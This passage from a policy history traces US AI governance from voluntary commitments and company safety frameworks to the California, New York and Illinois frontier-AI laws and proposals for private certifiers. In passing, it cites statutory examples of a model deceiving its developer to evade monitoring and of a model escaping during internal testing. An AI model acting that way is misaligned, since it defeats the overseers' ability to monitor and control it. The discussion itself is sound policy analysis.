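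This is an argument against requiring federal approval, but it gives little support to the self-assessments. Waymo and General Motors both filed early, but Waymo built the industry's best safety record, while General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary lost its permits. Two companies are too few to show whether filing improved safety, and comparing everyone who filed with everyone who did not could also mislead, since careful companies may be more willing to file. But a document that nobody evaluates and hardly any company updates seems unlikely to have prevented many crashes. At best, it helped new companies identify topics to consider and gave state officials some information.

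The record also cannot show how the companies would have behaved under guidance alone, because they never operated that way. NHTSA could investigate them and order recalls, injured people could sue, and after 2021 companies had to report their crashes. These measures are compatible with permissionless innovation, since they mostly deal with harm after it happens.

California's permits are much harder to reconcile with permissionless innovation, because a company needs one before its cars go on the road. Yet Waymo grew large in California with permits and in Arizona without them, so requiring permits did not stop the industry from developing. California's decisions also affected other states. In both 2023 and 2026, a California DMV order led a company to stop services in Arizona and Texas, where officials had relied on lighter rules.

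## The movement and the first voluntary AI safety pledges, 2021 to 2024

Carmakers that ignored voluntary guidance still had to deal with NHTSA, but AI developers had no comparable regulator. When general-purpose models became popular in late 2022, no American agency had a specific power to inspect or recall them. AI already had a great deal of soft law, however, and Thierer thought it was enough to build on.

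### AI soft law before the safety frameworks

The 634 programmes in Marchant and Gutierrez's database date from 2001 to 2019, and about 90% of them appeared in the last three years of that period, according to Brookings. Governments as well as industry created AI soft law. Public bodies created 36% of the programmes, alliances of government, companies and non-profits another 21%, and alliances of companies and non-profits 12%.

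About 30% of the programmes publicly mention some means of enforcement or implementation. That figure may overstate how many have a working one, because a programme can qualify by mentioning a committee, even if the committee never acts. Gutierrez and Marchant warn that people will doubt soft law's effectiveness unless participants have clear incentives to carry it out.

Most of the programmes were about the everyday effects of AI. The most common themes were education and labour displacement, transparency, and ethics. The catastrophes that later safety frameworks address were not among these themes, which is unsurprising because the collection ends before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020.

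The most important American addition after 2019 was NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023. The framework is soft law, but a 2021 statute required NIST to write it. It is a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI, modelled on NIST's earlier work on cybersecurity. It has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. An organisation assigns responsibilities, identifies where a system could cause harm, tests for those harms, and decides what to do about them. NIST let each organisation decide how much risk to accept, so a company could follow the whole process and still release a dangerous model.

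### Thierer's programme for AI

In *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right*, the first of two long studies he wrote for R Street that spring, Thierer (2023) welcomed the NIST framework and argued that Congress and the White House should treat AI as the Clinton administration had treated the internet. He mainly criticized the Biden administration's non-binding "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" from October 2022. It advised developers to test systems extensively before deployment, identify and reduce risks in advance, and in some cases get an independent ethics review.

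These are also the basic elements of a safety framework. Thierer wrote that such practices "are not inherently objectionable", but he thought that turning them into regulatory requirements would burden developers with a convoluted process for dealing with subjective and perhaps unforeseeable risks. He also did not object to developers regularly evaluating their algorithms for negative impacts as a best practice, and suggested occasional voluntary audits as one way to do it.

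Thierer also objected to the Blueprint's tone. It dwelt on dangers more than opportunities, and he wrote that "fear-driven policymaking undermines innovation culture". This objection concerns the reasons for acting, so it could apply even to a purely voluntary document. The Blueprint was voluntary, although the government that issued it might later make it binding.

The second study, Thierer's *Flexible, Pro-Innovation Governance Strategies for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), describes what he wanted instead. He admitted that AI soft law had so far been "aspirational" and that its success would depend on turning values into concrete development practices. Statements of values were already common. He cited a Swiss survey of 84 ethical frameworks that found them converging on five principles, including transparency and privacy. In another survey, 58% of 225 AI start-ups had adopted a set of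 principles.

Thierer recommends that companies handle some of the implementation themselves, by making boards responsible for ethics and appointing ethics committees, ethics officers, and ombudsmen or outside advisers. His own examples show that such bodies can be fragile. In 2019, Google closed an external advisory council within a week of launching it, after protests about some of the members. In 2022, Axon, which makes Tasers, announced that it would develop Taser-equipped drones to stop school shootings, against the advice of its AI ethics board. Nine members resigned, and the resulting publicity led Axon to halt the project.

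Beyond companies themselves, he relies on professional and standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. He suggests training and certifying AI ethics officers, as the main privacy association certifies privacy officers. Products that meet accepted standards might also carry a seal, like the Kitemark that the British Standards Institution has awarded since 1903. He thinks there may be too many competing efforts and wants some of them to merge.

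TRUSTe's history is a warning about seals, since a certifier that depends on its clients' fees has a reason not to fail them. Thierer's own argument against compulsory audits also applies to voluntary seals. He says auditing an algorithm is unlike auditing accounts, where the numbers either add up or do not, because no metric gives the correct amount of privacy, safety or security. If he is right, a voluntary seal might be cheaper and easier to revise than a compulsory audit, but customers would still not know exactly what it certified.

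Thierer's other objections to compulsory audits are about delay and politics. Some scholars had proposed modelling the audits on the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects. He reports that these studies used to be shorter than ten pages in some cases, but now average more than 600 and take four and a half years. Developers may update an AI system every week. He also feared that whichever party held power would use audits to push companies towards its own idea of safety or fairness, as the FCC had once done with broadcasters.

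The environmental statute is close to the worst precedent he could have chosen. An audit law could set deadlines or let a product go on sale during the audit. Better drafting would do less to answer the political objection, because somebody would still have to decide what counts as a harm.

Where soft law failed, Thierer would rely on existing law to address harm after it occurred. The FTC could pursue developers for false claims about their products, injured people could sue, and civil rights statutes would apply to discriminatory algorithms. Several agencies could order recalls. In February 2023, a recall obliged Tesla to update the driving software in more than 300,000 cars. Otherwise, government would mainly convene discussions, perhaps through a standing committee run by NTIA and NIST. He wrote that some restrictions in advance "may eventually become more necessary and perhaps workable",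 but he did not say what evidence would justify them.

A recall works well for a faulty car because the manufacturer can find and repair its cars, but it would not help much if someone had stolen a model's weights, since the developer could not get every copy back. Lawsuits also work best when the company that caused the harm can afford to pay for it.

### Alignment and red-teaming

In the April study, Thierer defines alignment broadly as making sure that algorithmic systems promote human values and well-being. AI safety researchers often use the word more narrowly, for the problem of getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intended. Thierer borrows one of their proposals, Paul Christiano's iterative amplification. A human first trains an AI weaker than the human. As the AI improves, the human uses several copies of it as assistants, and together they supervise the next round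 of training. The hope is that the supervisors always remain more capable than the system they are training and that it stays aligned at each step.

Thierer treats this as a model for governance as well as a training method. In his view, people will make AI safe by building in values, keeping humans involved, and correcting mistakes as they appear. He compares this to transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned in one task to another, and says AI systems should be able to carry over ethical principles too. This is more a hope than an argument, because Christiano was describing a research programme that might fail, and a system that transfers its skills to a new task will not necessarily transfer its ethical principles.

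He is more concrete about red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model produce harmful results so that the developer can fix the problem. He praises Anthropic's published work on it and agrees with the company's researchers that the field lacks shared norms for releasing the findings. He wants professional bodies, trade associations and other groups to help publicise the methods and results. So in April 2023 the movement's leading writer was asking AI companies to do more voluntary safety testing and to tell the public more about it.

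But the study does not treat catastrophic risk separately. Its general rule is that policy should reduce risks and not try to eliminate every hypothetical one. That rule is sensible when people can survive the first mistake and learn from it, but safety frameworks were a response to concern about mistakes people could not survive. In another R Street study that June, Thierer addressed existential risk and opposed proposals to pause AI development or put it under global control.

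Unusually, his April study also lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the organisations that formulate ethical guidelines and hold private developers to their commitments. Both published safety research, but they were also developers themselves, and the safety frameworks they later wrote applied to their own models.

### The argument over an "FDA for algorithms"

The phrase "an FDA for algorithms" comes from the title of a law review article by Andrew Tutt, and the idea became a serious proposal in 2023. At a Senate hearing in May, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called for a regime like that of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported licences for the most powerful models. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) lists Thierer and Chilson among the libertarian writers who quickly opposed licensing.

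Besides the objection in principle to making developers ask permission, Thierer's spring studies raise practical objections to requiring advance approval for AI. When NHTSA considered advance approval for automated vehicles in 2016, its model was aviation, where certification typically took three to five years. The Boeing 787 had needed about 200,000 hours of government staff time over eight years. Thierer expected that similar delays for AI would keep useful products from the public and lead developers to move abroad.

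He also thought licensing would protect established companies, and gave American broadcasting as an example. In the 1950s the FCC's licensing policies helped prevent DuMont from becoming a national television network, and there was no fourth national network until Fox, thirty years later. This is a reason to be suspicious when a leading AI company asks for licences, though the company may also sincerely believe its product is dangerous.

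Carpenter and Ezell are not members of the movement, but they agree that simply copying the FDA would work badly for AI. They define approval regulation as a regulator requiring a firm to test a product and using the results to decide whether the firm may go ahead. This works for drugs because the regulator can identify the molecule, knows which firms are developing it, can observe the trials, and has a good idea of what might go wrong. With the most capable AI models, it is hard to say what the product is, many parties make and adapt it, and nobody can put reliable probabilities on the worst harms.

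They also identify a benefit of approval that voluntary testing does not provide. A drug company tests more than it otherwise would because the regulator demands stronger evidence than the company would. It also has a reason to behave well, since it will need the same regulator's approval for its next drug. An AI company that tests its own model against its own threshold lacks that incentive, although it may have others, such as its reputation.

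Carpenter and Ezell point out that governments can require tests or disclosure without requiring approval, and that approval often coexists with lawsuits and self-regulation. So even a successful argument against licensing does not show that soft law is enough. A statute could require a company to test a model and publish the results, but let it release the model without approval. Thierer's complaints about cost and political interference could still apply to such a law, but his complaints about waiting for permission would not.

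### The White House commitments of July 2023

In July 2023, the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes eight commitments. The companies promised to conduct internal and external red-teaming of their models, share information about risks, protect model weights, and reward people who report vulnerabilities. They also promised to help users recognise AI-generated content, report publicly on their models' abilities and limits, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as disease and climate change.

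Thierer had recommended much of this three months earlier, but the attention to extreme risks was new. The red-teaming commitment covered a model's ability to help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons, to help find and exploit software flaws, and to copy itself.

The commitments covered less than the publicity suggested. The July version applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, so as written it covered only future products. The September version covered models more powerful than the signing company's own best. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on the same issues came into force. The White House was therefore using soft law as an interim step toward hard law, whereas Thierer hoped soft law would make much of that hard law unnecessary.

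The setting also raised the problem of jawboning. In its announcement, which Wang and colleagues quote, the administration said it would keep reminding the signatories of their duties and take "decisive action" to protect the public. A company could reasonably have taken this as a warning. Anyone who applied Thierer's account of the FCC consistently would ask what would have happened to a company that declined to sign. Such pressure would be a reason to object to the government's conduct, but not to think red-teaming a bad idea.

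The first safety frameworks had less government involvement. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December. In May 2024, at an international summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which asked each of them to publish such a framework. The signatories included Mistral AI from France, Samsung from South Korea and Zhipu from China. This supports Thierer's claim that soft law can cross borders more easily than statutes, at least in getting companies to sign.

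### How the companies scored

Wang and colleagues checked whether the companies had kept their promises to the White House. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. A company got a point if it had published enough evidence by December 31, 2024 that it had done what the indicator described. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 75.6%. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

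The 16 companies averaged 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80.0%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored 13.3%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, compared with 44.6% for the eight that signed in September.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Identifying AI-generated content | 92% |
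| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Information sharing | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Addressing society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outside reports of flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% |

The July group's two extra months probably explain little of the gap between the two groups, because both had more than fifteen months before the scoring. The July group included most of the leading developers, which had more relevant work to report and more people asking about it. The six highest scorers all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that four of them founded in the same month as the commitments. The forum may have helped its members comply, but companies that already took the subject seriously may also have been more likely to join.

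Companies scored lowest on the model weights commitment. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another because they give Palantir zero in their text but full marks in their tables. The lower figure matches their statement that eleven companies scored zero and none got full marks. Correcting the tables would lower the overall average by less than one percentage point. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, each meeting two of the three indicators.

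The scores may understate compliance. The researchers counted only what companies had published about themselves, and apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish anything. A company that scored zero might have had excellent security for its weights and kept quiet about it to avoid helping thieves, or it might have shared information with the government in confidence. Some of the eleven largely did not develop models, so the commitment to protect weights hardly applied to them.

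Still, secrecy does not explain everything. At least one company met each of the three indicators on weights, which suggests others could have disclosed similar information without much danger. Secrecy also does not explain why eight companies scored zero on rewards for reporting flaws, since a reward scheme works only if people know about it.

In other respects the scores are too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for identifying AI-generated content, but many of them made no audio or image models and so had nothing to label. The eight companies that made such models averaged 83.9%. The researchers also gave credit for a helpful step even when the company also did something that undermined it. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect.

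All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helped advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had red-teamed for every type of risk on the list, and only they had agreements to share non-public information with the government's AI Safety Institute. The companies did best where compliance took little effort or helped sell the product, much as websites in 2000 had found it easier to post a privacy policy than to give people access to their data.

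The study cannot show what the commitments caused. OpenAI and Anthropic were red-teaming their models before July 2023 and might have done everything they got credit for without the commitments. A 2024 MIT Technology Review article, which Wang and colleagues discuss, had the same limitation. Its reporter asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and six replied. She found more progress on red-teaming and watermarks than on sharing information and reporting to the public.

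Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments more than the companies. Nobody was assigned to monitor compliance, and much of the language was too vague to test. The companies promised, for example, to "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". The FTC would struggle to prove that a company had broken such a promise, which weakens the backstop that Thierer was counting on. The researchers recommend precise commitments suited to each company's business, followed about six months later by a public report on what the company has done. A defender of soft law could accept all of this, because none of it requires a statute.

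The low scores are also some evidence that any pressure from jawboning ended with the announcement. The companies may have felt unable to refuse the White House's invitation to sign, but most evidently did not feel obliged to prove that they had complied.

### The executive order and SB 1047

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that made part of the July pledges compulsory. It required developers of the most powerful models to notify the government when they trained one and to share the results of their red-team tests. Developers did not need the government's approval to release a model. Carpenter and Ezell treat the order as an example of compulsory reporting without a licence.

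Thierer criticised the order, warning that heavy-handed action by federal agencies could damage American competitiveness. In March he had already said he feared that the Blueprint would encourage agencies to regulate AI aggressively under "amorphous existing authority", and the order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law. He objected to the use of executive power, which was compatible with the favourable view of red-teaming he had expressed only six months earlier.

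President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but Wang and colleagues note that the voluntary commitments remained in place. Soft law outlasted hard law here partly because no one was enforcing the commitments, so no one needed to repeal them.

California came closer to turning safety frameworks into law. Senate Bill 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than a set amount of computing power. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol, follow it, and be able to shut the model down. It would also have had to hire an outside auditor each year from 2026. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer whose failures led to mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, among other harms.

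Chilson opposed the bill, as did Dean Ball, then a research fellow at Mercatus. Several of Thierer's earlier arguments supported their position. In March 2023, Thierer had warned that states might create a "patchwork of algorithmic mandates" that exposed developers to high compliance costs in advance and lawsuits afterwards. SB 1047 threatened to bring both, and it also required audits, which Thierer had supported only if they were voluntary.

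His strongest objections to licensing applied less well to the bill. The final version did not require an official to approve a model before its release, and each company would have written its own protocol, so there was no equivalent of the 600-page environmental study awaiting approval. A company with a serious safety framework would already have been doing much of what the bill required, but it would have lost the freedom to ignore or abandon that framework.

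OpenAI opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, and said that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic had criticised an earlier version but concluded after amendments that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He said California needed safety protocols for AI, but he objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models without considering whether they were used in high-risk settings.

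## Safety frameworks become law, and private governance is proposed, 2025 to early 2026

Governor Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 53 exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill by the same senator. According to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), SB 53 was the first American law on the safety of frontier AI. It took effect on January 1, 2026, and New York and Illinois passed similar laws. The three laws required the largest developers to write and follow safety frameworks, which companies had been publishing voluntarily since 2023.

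### What SB 53 added to company practice

The California legislature acknowledged in its findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), that the major developers had already established safety frameworks voluntarily "as an industry best practice". It added that not all developers were reporting consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

The law covers general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Most duties apply to developers of such models whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. Each must publish a framework describing how it sets capability thresholds, tests models against them, applies safeguards, uses outside evaluators, secures its model weights and manages the risks of using its own models internally.

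The framework has to cover only catastrophes, which the law defines as single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have contributed by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading human control.

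METR's comparison of leading companies' frameworks showed that they were already doing much of this. The law also requires a large developer to publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new model, but it accepts the technical reports, called system cards, that companies were already publishing.

The larger change is that a company must now comply with the framework it has written. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, normally every three months. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. An incident can be critical even if nobody is hurt, for example if a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This example does not include deception during a test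 designed to provoke it.

The law protects employees who report dangers. It also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Large developers cannot avoid these duties by having no framework, whereas companies could avoid the duties in the internet privacy codes by not adopting one.

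California's SB 53 still leaves the content of the framework to the company. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes this as trusting companies, which have much of the expertise, to design their own practices while government bodies verify their claims. The law sets no capability threshold of its own, and no official can use it to block a release. A company can therefore reduce its legal risk by promising less, as websites could when they wrote their privacy policies.

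In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the new law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high cybersecurity capability. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. OpenAI wrote the framework and could have stated that condition clearly, but a developer that drafts and interprets its own obligations has little reason to remove such ambiguities.

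### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 but wanted it rewritten. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amended act, which she signed in March 2026, uses much of the text of California's law. Illinois followed in July with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315).

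| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final version signed | September 29, 2025 | March 27, 2026 | July 6, 2026 |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
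| Annual independent audit | Not required | Not required | Required |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |

Under the New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer that fails to follow its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million, rising to $3 million for later violations. The act also bars large developers from operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement and paid their share of the new office's costs. The statement covers the company's name, addresses, owners and contacts. The company does not have to prove in it that a model is safe, although having to file and pay before operating looks like the kind of permission the movement opposes.

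Illinois went furthest beyond company practice. It was the first state to require an annual independent audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Under the Senate-passed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, including the duty to follow its own framework. The developer must give the auditor access to unredacted documents and publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

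That version also partly addresses the problem that TRUSTe had with its privacy seals. It prohibits the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and it prohibits basing the auditor's fee on its findings. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, who may want to be hired again the next year.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, found that New York's sponsors removed a requirement to use outside evaluators after fierce opposition. California added a similar requirement in July 2025 and later removed it. CSIS concluded that the heaviest proposals had failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. The companies' voluntary work had therefore largely determined what a politically acceptable statute would contain.

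Some free-market institutions were comfortable with the result. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Bailey uses the pacing problem, Thierer's main argument for soft law, to defend a statute. Disclosure laws are less likely to become outdated than technical requirements because a company can update its framework as its models change.

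On November 18, 2026, Newsom proposed going further than SB 53, with baseline safety standards, mandatory third-party oversight, emergency power to shut down AI systems, and a cap on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems (Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*).

### Thierer's case for preemption

Thierer had spent much of 2025 trying to prevent state laws of this kind. In May, he asked Congress for a "learning period moratorium" on state AI regulation in *Testimony, Hearing on “AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership”*. State legislators had introduced more than 1,000 AI-related bills in under five months, and he warned that small companies would face hundreds of conflicting definitions and compliance rules. One precedent he cited was the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which stopped states from singling out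 online commerce for special taxes.

To replace the state rules, he relied on existing law rather than voluntary codes, as he had in 2023 for cases where soft law failed. States could also have passed new laws that applied to all technologies alike, as long as they did not interfere with interstate AI commerce. A House committee had already approved a ten-year moratorium, but the Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1.

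On September 18, eleven days before Newsom signed SB 53, Thierer (2025) offered Congress a more detailed plan in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*. He wanted Congress to expressly preempt, or override, state regulation of frontier models. He argued that such rules affect companies and customers far outside the state, and that state officials lack the technical expertise and classified intelligence available to the federal government.

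This time Thierer did suggest replacements, some of them soft law. NIST and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would run a standing working group to coordinate federal and state policy, with help from multistakeholder meetings. NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework would provide a base for common standards. For frontier models, though, he wanted NIST and CAISI to "oversee" safety and security, and said Congress could give them more authority and money to do so. He also said Congress could consider new federal transparency requirements or liability rules.

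He did not argue in either hearing that the leading developers' existing safety frameworks made state legislation unnecessary. For the most powerful models, he looked instead to a federal agency, possibly with new powers. A federal transparency requirement might closely resemble SB 53, so part of his objection was to who would make the rules rather than to what they required.

Lawyers disagree about whether the three laws form the patchwork Thierer warned about. Levi and colleagues, who are corporate lawyers, say the Illinois law adds to one. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the laws "substantially harmonized" and says they amount to a de facto national standard. If that is right, Thierer's worry about conflicting rules is somewhat weaker, but his complaint that a few large states were making policy for the whole country is stronger.

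According to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026), all three states also let developers meet certain state duties by complying with equivalent federal standards. In California, officials may accept a federal guidance document on incident reporting for this purpose. A developer that chose this option and then departed from the guidance would violate state law, so federal guidance that is not itself binding could become binding on that developer in California.

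Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI law as of September 2026, according to lawyers at Morrison Foerster. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and raised the possibility of withholding federal funds from states with "onerous" ones. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* (2026) reports that the Justice Department was to look for laws that interfered with interstate commerce or free speech. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress recommendations for a light national framework that would override existing and future state laws.

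These measures shared Thierer's aim, but using an executive order fits poorly with his principles. He had told Congress that the Constitution gave Congress the lead role in protecting interstate commerce, and in 2023 he had criticised President Biden for governing AI by executive order. A president acting alone also cannot cancel a state law. The March recommendations are closer to Thierer's plan because they ask Congress to act. By June 2026 states were regulating AI more than before, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

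### Ball's proposal for private certifiers

Dean Ball, who had opposed SB 1047, thought that preventing bad state laws was not enough. In April 2025, he argued in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) that free societies have a legitimate interest in limiting catastrophic misuse of newly emerged capabilities. He was then at Mercatus and Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent oversight of AI, and soon joined the White House as an adviser.

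Ball proposed governing frontier companies rather than individual models, because developers change their models almost weekly. He doubted that a conventional government regulator could keep up, but he also did not want to leave the job to lawsuits, on which Thierer would partly rely. Under existing tort law, which compensates people for wrongful injuries, a victim might sue a developer whose customer had used its model to cause harm. Judges and juries with no special knowledge of AI would then set the first safety standards, in whatever order the cases arose.

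He also argued that plaintiffs in such lawsuits would often blame the wrong company. His example was Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese start-up built partly on models from Anthropic and Alibaba. If a business used Manus to harm someone in the United States, Anthropic would be the easiest company to sue, however little it had contributed to the harm. Ball compared general-purpose AI to electricity and the telephone, whose providers are not usually liable when customers use them to commit fraud.

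Under his alternative, a legislature would create a government commission to license private certifiers that have technical expertise and are independent of the industry. The certifiers would publish safety and security standards. Developers could choose whether to seek certification, and those that did would undergo annual audits.

A certified developer would be immune from tort claims over harm that other people caused by misusing its models. It would remain liable for its own conduct, so if one of its models escaped during internal testing and defrauded people, the victims could still sue. It would also lose the protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Civil rights, consumer protection and other statutes would apply as before. Ball was willing to weaken the immunity, for example by limiting it to incidents that caused less than $500 million in damage, although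 he expected fewer companies to join if the protection were weaker.

Ball's plan needs a statute and a public commission, so it is not purely soft law. It resembles Ohio's legal defence for businesses that follow a recognised cybersecurity standard. Ball adds a certifier to check that the developer follows the standard, and has certifiers compete over what the standard should be. He hoped the certifiers would use AI to invent better methods of testing and monitoring. Much of the plan came from Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark's work on "regulatory markets", and Ball notes that Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies the plan would cover.

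### Would certifiers compete by being lenient?

The obvious danger is that developers will choose whichever certifier demands least. TRUSTe's record makes this more than a theoretical worry.

Ball's answer is that all of a certifier's clients would lose their immunity if the certifier lost its licence. The commission could revoke the licence if the certifier's poor oversight allowed one developer to release a model that caused a major harm, or if the certifier ignored violations. A careful developer would therefore have a reason to avoid a certifier with careless clients. The commission would also review every certifier periodically.

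The commission would be a real improvement on TRUSTe's situation, which involved no such oversight apart from the FTC's eventual action for deception. But Ball admits that revocation is a "blunt instrument" and expects the commission to use it only for serious misconduct. If one certifier covered most of the industry, officials might hesitate to remove so many developers' protection at once. The penalty is also limited, since a developer that lost its immunity would face only the same lawsuits as a company that had never joined. How well the threat of revocation deters lenient certification depends on how much developers fear those lawsuits.

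Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, rejects the bargain. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, ARI argues that government must set mandatory standards and that complying with them should not protect a company from liability. It accepts that approved private auditors might eventually do much of the checking, but argues that a healthy market of such firms does not yet exist and that government must do the work until it does. This is a serious practical objection to Ball's plan, although a legislature might help create that market by offering immunity to certified companies.

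California considered a bill close to Ball's idea in 2025. Senate Bill 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers. Certification would have helped developers defend against claims for personal injury and property damage. Fathom supported the bill. It differed from Ball's outline mainly in having an elected law enforcement official choose the certifiers, whereas Ball wanted a commission that included technical experts. The legislature passed SB 53 that year but not SB 813.

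Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas who has written with Thierer, relies more heavily on the market. In *The Case for Private AI Governance*, published in The Regulatory Review, he argues that companies can be better policy laboratories than states. They can test a safeguard on millions of users, measure the results and change the rule without a formal public consultation. Users who dislike one company's rules can switch to another, but people outside California cannot vote out the California officials whose laws affect them.

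Frazier concedes that this requires a competitive market, and that companies may keep the results of their experiments secret. His remedy is the regulatory sandbox, in which a company shares information with the state in return for lighter penalties for certain harms. This approach might work well for privacy settings or a chatbot's treatment of its users, because customers can notice these things and leave. It is much less suited to the harms that safety frameworks address. The victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack may never have used the model, and the attacker probably has no reason to stop using it. Ball's certifiers could act on behalf of such victims, whom market pressure does not protect.

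### Why companies revised their frameworks

Developers also changed their own rules in this period. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework allowing it to relax some requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. In May, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard the model would have to meet to exclude some threats from insiders with access to the relevant systems.

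Anthropic made a much larger change in February 2026 with the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Since 2023 it had promised to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and moves many of the most demanding safeguards to the industry list. Anthropic no longer promises to pause in every such case regardless of what its competitors do. Instead, it committed to publish a roadmap of safety goals and, every three to six months, detailed risk reports, some of which will be reviewed externally.

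Anthropic gave several reasons. It had hoped its thresholds would help governments and other developers agree on when a model was dangerous, but the tests often gave ambiguous results, and governments had been slow to act. Some of the security measures it had planned for more advanced models might be impossible for one company without state help. It also argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace, and the world might become less safe.

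Critics thought the company was abandoning its promise just as keeping it was about to become expensive. ARI says that each of the three leading developers had retreated from or worked around its commitments within two years, and that "no external standard stood in the way". Chris Painter of METR told *Time* magazine that he understood the reasons but worried that, without a fixed point at which the company must stop, danger could build up gradually without setting off an alarm.

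Defenders of soft law say that one of its main advantages is the freedom to revise it. Anthropic wrote its first policy in 2023, before anyone knew how models would develop or which tests would be useful, and a statute with the same contents might have locked in the policy's mistakes. Frazier praises companies' ability to reform their policies as technology changes, and Marchant makes the same point about scientists who update their standards for stem cell research.

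This defence works well for the changes Anthropic made to its policy because its tests were inconclusive, but less well for a change made because competitors were not bound by the same promise. Anthropic could relax its own standards without anyone's agreement, which a single laboratory cannot do with the stem cell standards.

SB 53 preserves most of this freedom. A large developer may change its framework whenever it likes, but must publish any material change and its justification within 30 days. No official has to approve the change or judge whether the justification is good.

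## Voluntary federal review and the Joint Commitment, April to December 2026

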